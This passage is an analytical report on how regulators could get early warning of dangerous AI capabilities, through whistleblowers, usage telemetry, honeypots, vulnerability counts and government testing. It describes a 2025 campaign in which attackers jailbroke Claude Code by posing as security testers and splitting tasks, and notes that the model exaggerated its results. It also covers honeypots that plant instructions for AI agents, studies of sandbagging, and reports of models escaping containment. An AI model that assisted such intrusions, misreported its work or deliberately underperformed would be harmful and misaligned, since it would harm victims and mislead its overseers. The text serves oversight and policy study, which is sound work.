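In the paper's main example, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The government and the company use the model to repair those flaws, so when a hostile country builds a similar model a year later and attacks, it achieves very little. A one-year gap now looks optimistic, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months.

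Unlike the responsible reporting scheme of Kolt and colleagues, which relied on providers to report, this scheme takes reports from anyone, so it could catch a capability that the provider has missed or played down. But O'Brien and colleagues found that finders had good reasons to stay silent. Many had signed non-disclosure agreements, and no office clearly had the job of receiving voluntary reports. Some also faced legal risks. A person whose prompts led a model to work out nuclear secrets might be committing a crime by receiving them. Others would have to break the law to prove what they had found, for example by making a banned drug to test the model's recipe.

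The proposal covers only American companies and the US government, and its preferred version needs Congress to create the coordinator. In 2024 the Commerce Department collected some capability reports under President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force.

### Evaluators under contract

Contracted evaluators often have much better access than independent researchers but less freedom to discuss what they find, as METR's terms for testing GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a provider won't hand over an unreleased model if its competitors will soon read the details. But a contract can also keep those details from the regulator.

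Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model can take over a well-defended network, but the company replies that the test was too easy and tells the regulator that the model is below its threshold. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle such a disagreement and no whistleblower protection for contracted evaluators. The evaluator can refuse to endorse the company's conclusion, but it may need the company's cooperation to test the next model.

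A regulator could ask for a standard clause in these contracts that lets evaluators give it their findings in confidence. It can also hire evaluators itself. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the European Commission had hired several outside specialists, including METR, to help it recognise signs that models are evading human oversight. They must give the Commission the results of that work. But an evaluator that also works with providers may learn things under one agreement that it cannot use under another.

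### The EU's Scientific Panel

The AI Act gives one group of outside experts, its Scientific Panel, a formal way to raise the alarm. The European Commission, which appointed the panel in June 2026, says most of its 60 members are academics. Members must not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90* text, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets Article 51's conditions for a model with systemic risk. An alert must give a contact point at the provider, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel considers relevant, including evidence it gathered itself.

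The Article 51 ground is especially useful for early detection because it concerns what a model can do and doesn't require an incident. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but after an alert the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute. Kimi K2.5 is the sort of model that could fall below this threshold and still deserve attention.

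*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time, but a simple majority of the panel, 31 of its 60 members, must approve it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only once the alert is complete. It can demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model, or move towards requiring changes or a withdrawal. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert.

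A majority vote should prevent most frivolous alerts but could be slow. Perhaps only a handful of members can judge a finding in virology, and they would have to persuade more than two dozen colleagues. The panel can vote by "silence procedure", which normally counts members who don't object as agreeing, and that might help. Money is another small discouragement, because the Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests but apparently not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

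Panel members also have little inside information. They can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, but a third of the panel must support the request and the AI Office can refuse it. Without such documents, they know mostly what other outside researchers know, and they would need an insider's help to raise an alert about an unreleased model.

The panel does not appear to have issued an alert by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work so far without mentioning one. The panel could still have issued one, because the rules on what it must publish don't specifically mention alerts.

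Its influence so far has been less formal. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are good questions, but the panel met eleven weeks after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. However, the AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August.

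### Employees

An employee who spoke candidly helped end regulators' long wait for the truth about Volkswagen, but the Boeing employees who knew about the alarming simulator result apparently never told the FAA. A regulator can make it less dangerous for employees to speak up, though it can hardly count on them to do so.

| | Who gets protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
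| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to act |
| EU, Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | AI Office or national authorities; the public in limited cases |
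| UK, Employment Rights Act | Workers, including many contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, or attempts to conceal these | Employer or a listed regulator; others under stricter conditions |

SB 53 also bars companies from using contracts to prevent these disclosures and requires large providers to run an anonymous internal channel. However, it doesn't cover contractors, or employees whose jobs don't involve safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a dangerous capability while working on something else may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly concerns legal violations.

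The AI Office's channel is open to people who work with AI providers, and the GRC Report says the Commission promises to keep what they send confidential. The channel is weaker for people outside the EU because the directive works through the national laws of EU countries. An engineer in San Francisco can send a tip to Brussels but probably can't rely on European law to get their job back if fired for it.

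Under British law, a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger can report it in the public interest, and any contract term that forbids this has no effect. But as of 2025, the government's list of regulators who can receive such reports had no entry for advanced AI. AISI would understand a report about a dangerous capability better than almost anyone, but it is not a regulator.

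The hardest case is an employee who has seen something alarming but thinks no one has broken the law. In the earlier example, the company discovers its model's hacking ability in March. Suppose one of its testers thinks September is too late to report it.

In California, the tester would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 defines. A powerful model might not meet that test on a secure server, but it might if the server is badly protected or if hundreds of loosely supervised agents are already using the model. In the EU, the tester would have to suspect a breach. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which is broad enough to cover careless handling of a new capability, but a tester who thinks the company is handling it properly has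 no breach to report. The requirement is easiest to meet under British law, where a likely danger to someone's safety is enough even if the company is acting legally.

Outside these protections, an employee can generally discuss only public information and personal opinions, and some contracts restrict even opinions. US trade secret law gives people immunity for disclosing secrets in confidence to officials, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly asked for a "right to warn" about AI risks. SB 53 grants some employees part of that right for the largest dangers.

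A tip can be useful without containing any secrets, though. If a regulator can compel answers, an employee need only suggest what to ask. An employee who said "Ask for the March test results" would reveal almost nothing, and the AI Office could then formally demand the documents. The same tip would be much less useful to AISI, which would have to rely on the company's goodwill.

These channels are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone uses them. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of employees' reports each year, which should give the first real indication. Information also sometimes gets out without a whistleblower, as when news of Anthropic's Mythos model leaked by accident.

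### False alarms, publicity and dangerous details

If regulators make it easier to raise the alarm, they will get more bad reports. O'Brien and colleagues warn that vague definitions could make companies report too much to avoid liability, and they give the example of the American hotline for child abuse images, which has struggled with the volume of reports. A coordinator needs enough expert staff to sort the reports, or the serious ones will wait with the rest. Better reporting forms would also help. Companies told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that they need to know which version of a model someone used and how they accessed it, but most forms ask only for the model's name.

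Some people raise the alarm to get attention, since a frightening result can bring a researcher publicity and a security firm new customers. The Scientific Panel's members must publish their interests, which is sensible, but a self-interested researcher can still be right. Asking for the full prompts, the date and the model version is more useful than examining a researcher's interests, because it lets someone else repeat the test. In the Grok case, separate counts roughly agreed, and that mattered more than anyone's motives.

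A report with enough detail to check may also have enough detail to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the coordinator collect only the information it needs to sort reports. The form from Longpre, Zhu and colleagues keeps no central copy of reports, because a store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. A researcher worried about a model's biological capabilities could send the regulator its score on a virology test and withhold the answers until a qualified official asks for them. The rules for handling evidence need to be clear beforehand. Possessing child abuse images, for example, can be a crime even when they are evidence, and few existing reporting systems tell people what to do with them.

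If only the company and an agency know about a secret report, nobody else can tell whether the agency acted on it. One compromise would be to publish, after a fixed period, the date of each serious report, the general type of capability and what the agency did, but not the technical details. Attackers would learn very little from that, and an agency that had ignored a warning would have to explain why.

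## What can usage data show, and who holds it?

Usage telemetry is a continuous record of what people ask a model to do, how often, and with which tools. It can reveal a change that no victim, researcher or employee has noticed. Providers hold most of it, but other companies and some volunteer software projects also hold useful records.

### Use and ability

A million requests to a chatbot to find flaws in software would show what people want from it, but the answers could still be worthless. During 2025 people sent curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, so many worthless AI-written security reports that the project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. From March the reports came about twice as fast as in 2025, but 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a rate as before the surge in AI-written reports, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a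 post on the blog of curl's lead developer. Almost all the reports now involved AI.

A regulator that counted the AI-written vulnerability reports sent to curl would have raised a false alarm in 2025. The share that curl's developers confirmed was much better evidence, because the developers checking the reports were not the people who had used AI to produce them. Ending payments for reports probably discouraged some invalid ones, but it can't explain why real findings increased.

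Customers who keep paying to use a model for a task presumably get something from it, but repeated use is weaker evidence of ability when nobody checks the model's work. Test results can help an analyst interpret usage. If a model does well on a virology test, users' questions about failed virus experiments deserve more attention than they did when the model's answers were mostly wrong.

### How Clio summarises conversations

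A provider can normally record the text of each conversation, the account, the time, the tools the model used and any warnings from its safety filters. Nobody could read it all, and much of it is private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to summarise it with AI. It works in five steps:

1. A model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Ordinary software records others, such as its length.
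2. Software turns each topic description into a list of numbers, with similar topics getting similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. The system arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy, from broad categories down to narrow tasks.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by attributes such as growth rate.

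Clio has four privacy layers. The model is told to omit private details when it describes a conversation, and again when it summarises a group. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model then removes any summary that still contains private information. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider would struggle to argue that this monitoring is too expensive.

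Clio's minimum group size would hide a lone user getting help with a pathogen. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the size limits and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. But Clio still looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It has been better at catching groups of accounts that produced spam and accounts that illegitimately resold access to Claude.

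Clio's most relevant use for a regulator came in October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Staff used Clio to look for risks they had not predicted in conversations where Claude was doing this. A regulator with similar summaries could learn within days what people were doing with a new ability, though only after its release. The summaries would also have gaps. Clio's published results leave out business customers, and even the safety runs exclude some organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from retaining their data.

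### The espionage campaign of 2025

Providers also publish reports on misuse they have stopped. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) states that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

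The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and their own software passed them to several copies of Claude. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

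Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so sustained. It spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it found them, and told the authorities and some of the organisations affected. It published its report on 13 November, about two months after first noticing the operation.

Outsiders could check very little of this, because the report names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders could look for in their own logs. The organisations that Anthropic contacted could compare its account with their records, so some officials may know much more than the public. The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret. Claude made thousands of requests, at times several a second, which is good evidence that software was doing the work but poor evidence of how difficult the work was, and the attackers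 mostly used common open-source tools. Anthropic also said that Claude had exaggerated its findings and claimed to have passwords that didn't work, an unflattering detail that makes the rest somewhat more believable.

The report was still an early warning, because it described an AI carrying out most stages of a network attack five months before Mythos Preview took over AISI's practice network. But Anthropic produced the evidence and decided what to publish and when, so the report isn't an independent signal. A company may publish to look vigilant or stay quiet to avoid embarrassment, so its silence doesn't mean that nothing happened. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware research, lists 37 tracked groups for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, while the November 2025 report covered one. Misuse may have grown, but Anthropic may also have changed what it reports.

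### What other companies can see

Several other kinds of organisation hold records that a new capability might affect. The times below are rough estimates, counted from when people start using the capability.

| Who holds the data | What a new capability might change | How soon | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and computing suppliers | Customers run far more agents, or send unusual traffic to other networks | Days | Lower prices, ordinary growth, legitimate security tests |
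| Services that route requests between models | Customers move one kind of work to a new model and stay | Days to weeks | Discounts, faster responses, fashion |
| Network defenders | Attackers exploit harder flaws, or work much faster | Days to months | Better detection, skilled people |
| Decoy servers | AI agents break into better-defended decoys | Hours to days | Researchers' own tests, more agents of the same ability |
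| Public code repositories | Developers fix more flaws, including very old ones | Days to weeks | More effort, new tools around the same model |
| Vulnerability databases | More serious flaws, some credited to AI | Weeks to months | Publishing policies, staffing, more people searching |

A cloud company that rents out processors can usually see a customer's bill and network traffic, but it doesn't normally monitor what the customer's programs do. If it sells access to another company's model, it also handles the requests sent to that model, though contracts may restrict what it can keep or examine. Suppliers' records are also relevant to unreleased models, because they show how much computing power a provider has. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models as well as running clouds, so their data can be an independent source on some other providers but not on their own work.

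Routing services, such as OpenRouter, let a customer send requests to many companies' models through one account. These services can compare the use of models from competing providers, which no single provider can do with its own logs. If security firms all moved to a new model in its first week and stayed after the introductory discount ended, the model would probably be better at their work. But a routing service has no data on a model until the provider offers it there, and a careful criminal could avoid these services.

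Network defenders see attacks regardless of which AI model the attacker used. In May 2026 Google's threat intelligence group found that a criminal group had an exploit apparently built with AI and was planning to use it widely. The exploit relied on a mistake in the software's logic, a kind of flaw that conventional scanners tend to miss. Google helped the software's maker deal with the flaw before the attack and did not think its own Gemini model was involved, according to The Next Web. This is the sort of evidence a regulator needs, but the defenders couldn't say which provider to question, and Google's judgment about its own model was not independent.

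### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a computer that its owner leaves easy to attack to study whoever breaks in. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, adapted the idea to catch AI agents. Their group, Palisade Research, put decoys at ten internet addresses in various countries and gave some of them tempting names that suggested government defence systems.

The decoys contained hidden instructions addressed to an AI, in places such as the welcome message. One told the visitor to run an odd command before continuing. Ordinary hacking programs ignore such text because they can't interpret it. A person can follow the instructions but needs several seconds to read and type, while the team's test agents typically answered in 1.7 seconds. A visitor that followed the instructions quickly was therefore probably an AI agent. The system then tried to get such a visitor to reveal its original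 orders.

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents, or roughly one per million attempts. At least one of the eight took more than ten seconds between commands and was more likely a person playing along. These results date from January 2025, so they are weak evidence of how many agents there are today, but they provide a baseline from before the large rise in AI hacking ability.

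A higher count now would show that more attackers use agents, but not that the agents are more capable, since almost anything can break into a server built to be easy. A regulator could learn more by recording how far agents get through a series of decoys with progressively stronger defences. Even then, the best attackers might never visit the decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, notes that some agents can recognise decoys and skip them. Newer models may also be better at ignoring hidden instructions, so the count could fall as the danger grows.

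Identifying the model is harder still. *Say Shibboleth* describes two recent systems that keep an agent busy with false files and responses but don't reveal which model it uses. Another system, BlackSea, plants booby-trapped files that run code on the attacker's own machine. This can reveal a lot, but in many countries a private company would probably be committing a crime by using it.

### The flood of software flaws in 2026

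The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue assigns numbers to publicly known software flaws. Anyone can see how many flaws it has listed over the years. If AI had become much better at finding flaws, that count should have risen, perhaps before any provider reported the improvement.

Usage data can be compared with the dates of two Anthropic announcements. On 5 February 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). On 7 April, it announced Mythos Preview, which could also exploit flaws with little human help.

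Firefox, the web browser, has the clearest monthly figures. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, transcribed them from a chart by the browser's developer, Mozilla:

| Month | Security flaws fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 21.5 (lowest 17, highest 31) |
| January 2026 | 25 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

Suppose a regulator had set an alarm for any month more than three standard deviations above the 2025 average. The standard deviation was about 4.2, so the limit was

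21.5 + 3 × 4.2 ≈ 34

January would not have set off the alarm, but February would have, easily. Mozilla released that month's main batch of fixes in late February, about three weeks after the first announcement and six weeks before the second. (Mozilla published the chart only in May, so the regulator would have had to count the fixes itself.)

However, much of February's rise came from Anthropic. Its researchers scanned Firefox for two weeks in January and found 22 of the 52 Firefox flaws that received CVE numbers in February, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI uncovers over 100 security vulnerabilities in Firefox*. If the company had kept the model to itself, the alarm might not have gone off.

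April's jump also had more than one cause. According to the breakdown in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mythos Preview found roughly 310 of the 423 flaws. But Mozilla had also spent the previous weeks building software that let models run tests and discard their own mistakes, and it credits both this software and the better models for the jump. An observer who had only the monthly total couldn't have told how much each contributed.

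Other projects showed the change at different times:

| Public evidence | Date | Compared with 5 February | Compared with 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's AI found all 12 flaws in an OpenSSL security release | 27 January | 9 days before | 10 weeks before |
| Firefox fixes pass the alarm limit | Late February | 3 weeks after | 6 weeks before |
| A Linux kernel developer describes 5–10 security reports a day, most of them correct | 3 April | 8 weeks after | 4 days before |
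| curl reports higher volume and quality | 22 April | 11 weeks after | 2 weeks after |

The earliest warning came from a security release for OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. It credited twelve flaws to AISLE, a firm that is not one of the major providers. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's post as saying that it also found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 numbers. AISLE had an obvious interest in advertising this, but OpenSSL's developers had accepted the flaws as real. A regulator that read the credits on security releases would have had this warning nine days before the February announcement, but twelve flaws wouldn't have stood out in a national total.

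The national totals were almost useless as an early warning. Greig (2026), in *Google*, cites figures from the US cybersecurity agency CISA showing that submissions to the National Vulnerability Database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. In the first quarter of 2026 they were a third higher than a year earlier, barely above the existing trend. The obvious rise came later. Google counted 5,045 new flaws in January and 10,740 in August. Epoch AI tracked only serious flaws reported by 21 well-known organisations, to exclude unreliable submissions, and found that June's total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement. By then the announcement was two months old and had itself prompted more people to look for flaws.

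CVE totals also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Linux kernel project published 432 CVEs in under 36 hours in July, and Gutmann (2026), a computer scientist, asked on a security mailing list whether this just resulted from how the project assigns the numbers. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* warns that a fall in the count may only mean that analysts are ill or on holiday.

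Finding a flaw is also a different skill from exploiting it. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws it had found in Firefox. After several hundred attempts costing about $4,000, it succeeded with two, and both exploits worked only because the testers had removed some of the browser's defences. The February figures could therefore have warned a regulator that models were getting good at finding flaws, but not that Mythos Preview would be good at exploiting them.

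A count of the flaws that attackers use comes closer to measuring that danger. Google recorded 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. That is about two-thirds more a month, a smaller rise than in the number of flaws found. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws that AI had found. But exploited flaws can be counted only after an attack, so this measure lags behind the count of discoveries.

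A regulator would gain the most time by asking the people who receive the reports. Linux developers had known about the surge since the start of the year. They were also getting duplicates, where two people using different tools had found the same flaw, a sign that the ability is no longer confined to one company. A regulator could ask a dozen large projects each month how many reports they received, how many they confirmed, and how many were duplicates. It would then have had January's numbers in early February instead of reading about them in April. However, the figures seldom show which provider to question, because people who report flaws rarely name the model they used, at least at curl.

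### Access without reading everyone's conversations

Police can generally get a court order for a suspect's records, but this doesn't help a regulator that has no suspect and wants to know whether a kind of use is growing. The AI Office's power to demand information doesn't cover a cloud company or router that isn't itself a provider, so the office would probably need that company's cooperation or a new law.

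Giving a regulator routine access to people's conversations would be a serious intrusion and would push customers towards services that keep no records. It would be better to copy Sentinel, the American drug safety system, and ask every company only for totals, such as how many accounts used a model to move through a computer network and how often the model succeeded.

Unlike Sentinel's insurers, a provider would be answering questions about its own product. The regulator could check its answers by planting invented conversations through ordinary accounts and seeing whether they appeared in the totals, much as Anthropic tested Clio. A provider that left out inconvenient cases would risk leaving out some of the planted ones.

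Totals also protect privacy better than written summaries. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio's descriptions are too rich for formal privacy guarantees, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from them. Companies have their own reasons to keep usage figures secret, since competitors could learn from them who a company's customers are and what they want. A regulator could address this concern by keeping each company's figures confidential and publishing only the combined trend.

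### Models on private machines

Usage data doesn't cover people who download an open-weight model and run it at home, because no provider or router is there to log their use. The website that hosts the model can count downloads but can't track what people do afterwards. Anyone who has the model can also make any number of copies. Criminals have good reason to run models this way, and the attackers that Britain's NCSC described in November were already using open-weight models.

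Hackers with private models still leave traces on the networks they attack, so defenders and decoys can detect some of them. A person who uses a private model to grow a virus may leave no traces until they order materials. The only usage data could then be the sales records of companies that make DNA, which would show what the person bought but not that they had used a model.

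## What can a regulator find by testing models itself?

A regulator can give a model a dangerous task under controlled conditions and record how far it gets, without waiting for someone else to use, notice or report a dangerous capability. Government testing institutes have done most of this work so far. The EU's AI Office, which is a regulator, has had the power to demand a model for testing only since August 2026.

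### The steps of a test

The tester first needs access, preferably to a version of the model without its safeguards. With the public version, a refusal and a failure can look the same. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, gave the same hacking task to two related models. One declined because it had no credentials, while the other, which was tuned for security work, carried it out, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. A tester who had tried only the first model might have concluded that neither could do it.

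AISI tests models on 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. This is the small practice network that Claude Mythos Preview took over in April.

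A cyber range with a planted route is easier to break into than a real network, because a way in certainly exists. Single planted flaws are also easier to find than real ones. Nearly all the models in Booz Allen's tests found a planted flaw, but all nine models tested on a genuine flaw in a large software library scored zero. Mythos Preview has found hundreds of real flaws in Firefox, so those zero scores may reflect the setup or the choice of models as much as the limits of AI.

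The tester then tries to draw out the model's best performance and repeats each task, since a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. An early version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This difference could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still come out ahead by at least this much almost one time in five. With ten runs, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs in one set of results and 3 of 10 in another.

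A success rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, which gives an official with no technical background some idea of what the model did. Comparing with earlier models is easier, because the tester can run them on the same task in the same week. On AISI's hardest narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are probably too close to rank, but both are clearly ahead of GPT-5.4.

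Finally, the tester reports the result with its uncertainty. The report should include the number of runs, the budget for each, the tools the model had and anything that went wrong, because each of these can change the result.

### How weak elicitation hides a capability

Computing budget has the best-measured effect. Testers usually count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and stop a run when it reaches a limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured what happened when the institute raised the limit:

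| What AISI measured | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time | About 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | About 14 hours (50 million) |
| The same, for one recent model | About 40 minutes (2.5 million) | About 4 hours (50 million) |
| Narrow hacking tasks | Around 8% unsolved below 10 million | Solved at 10 million or more, some only at 50 million |
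| The Last Ones | No model completes it below 30 million | Some do |

A regulator that used the smaller budget would think the best models could handle a morning's work when they could handle nearly two working days. In the example of the 16-hour danger threshold, a measured horizon of 2 hours is three doublings below the threshold, while one of 14 hours has almost reached it.

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that agents use thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person one minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are usually the ones a regulator worries about. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens, so a fixed limit understates their abilities more with each generation. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million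 tokens than at 2.5 million, a difference that would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

More computing doesn't always raise scores. On a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. A model that gives advice about a virus can't check whether the virus grows, so a bigger budget will probably raise a low biology score less than a low hacking score.

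The tools a model is given can matter as much as computing power. Booz Allen had ranked models by the threat they posed, but the ranking disappeared once the models had a cheap piece of software. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for a coding test suggest that better elicitation has a similarly large effect. Some failures are the tester's fault. AISI warns that a bug in the test can stop an agent from solving a task, and that a pass rate doesn't show whether a little more engineering would raise it. AISI therefore also reads transcripts to find out why an agent failed.

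Further training is the most powerful method and the hardest for an outsider to use, since it requires the model's weights or a provider willing to do the training. In 2025 AISI published an "auditing game" that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse than it can. One team trained some models to underperform, and another team tried to pick them out. Better prompts didn't reliably bring back the hidden ability, but further training did, even when the testers had only one correct answer to train on. Further training also improved some of the models that hadn't been taught to underperform, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters to a regulator, which needs to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for the low score.

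Training can also make a reassuring result more convincing. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained it to be as good at biology and hacking as they could, as an attacker might. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3 model. That is much better evidence of safety than a low score from the original model, although a later attacker may know better training methods.

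A tester can never be sure of having tried everything. AISI's practical answer is to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the tester should report that score as a minimum.

### What it means when a model never succeeds

Suppose a model attacks a network ten times and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each run is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this equal to 5%:

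(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

At 95% confidence, the model's true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. At that rate, an attacker who gave it ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of breaking in at least once.

More runs lower the ceiling, but slowly:

| Runs, all failures | Highest true success rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
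| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger numbers of runs, the ceiling is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. How many runs a regulator needs depends on how many attempts an attacker could make. Ten failures may be enough if each attempt takes months and exposes the attacker to arrest, as an attempt to make a biological weapon might, but not if an attempt costs $168 and the attacker can make thousands. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which a government can easily afford for a model it is seriously worried about.

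The calculation accounts only for luck, and it holds only if the runs are independent and the tester gave the model a fair chance. If a broken tool made the task impossible, 300 failures are no more informative than one. A regulator should therefore have a person or a stronger model solve the task before treating zero successes as reassuring.

A finding that no model has completed a test can also go out of date. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, no model had completed Cooling Tower, a test on a simulated industrial control system. The newer version of Mythos Preview later completed it in 3 of 10 runs.

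### AISI's hardest network

After Mythos Preview beat The Last Ones, AISI needed a harder test. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many practices that experts recommend to real companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike the earlier test, no deliberately planted way in. The builders did not know for certain that anyone could break in.

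| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

By the same arithmetic, twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

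Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in real life. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same extra access, in which case the error can't explain why the newer models did so much better, though it could explain why they succeeded every time. AISI could find out by correcting the error and running the test again.

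The missing defenders may matter more, because the model's weakest skill, evading detection, hardly matters on an unguarded network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models, reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict AISI's result. The two organisations may have meant different things by "hardened", or the model may have had a larger budget or more help from the setup error in AISI's test. A regulator with only one of these evaluations would have either underestimated the danger or slightly overestimated it.

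AISI considers its result consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. Zero Energy is closer to a test of the second ability. It is a single network, so it can't show that a model can exploit flaws in many systems, as the first requires.

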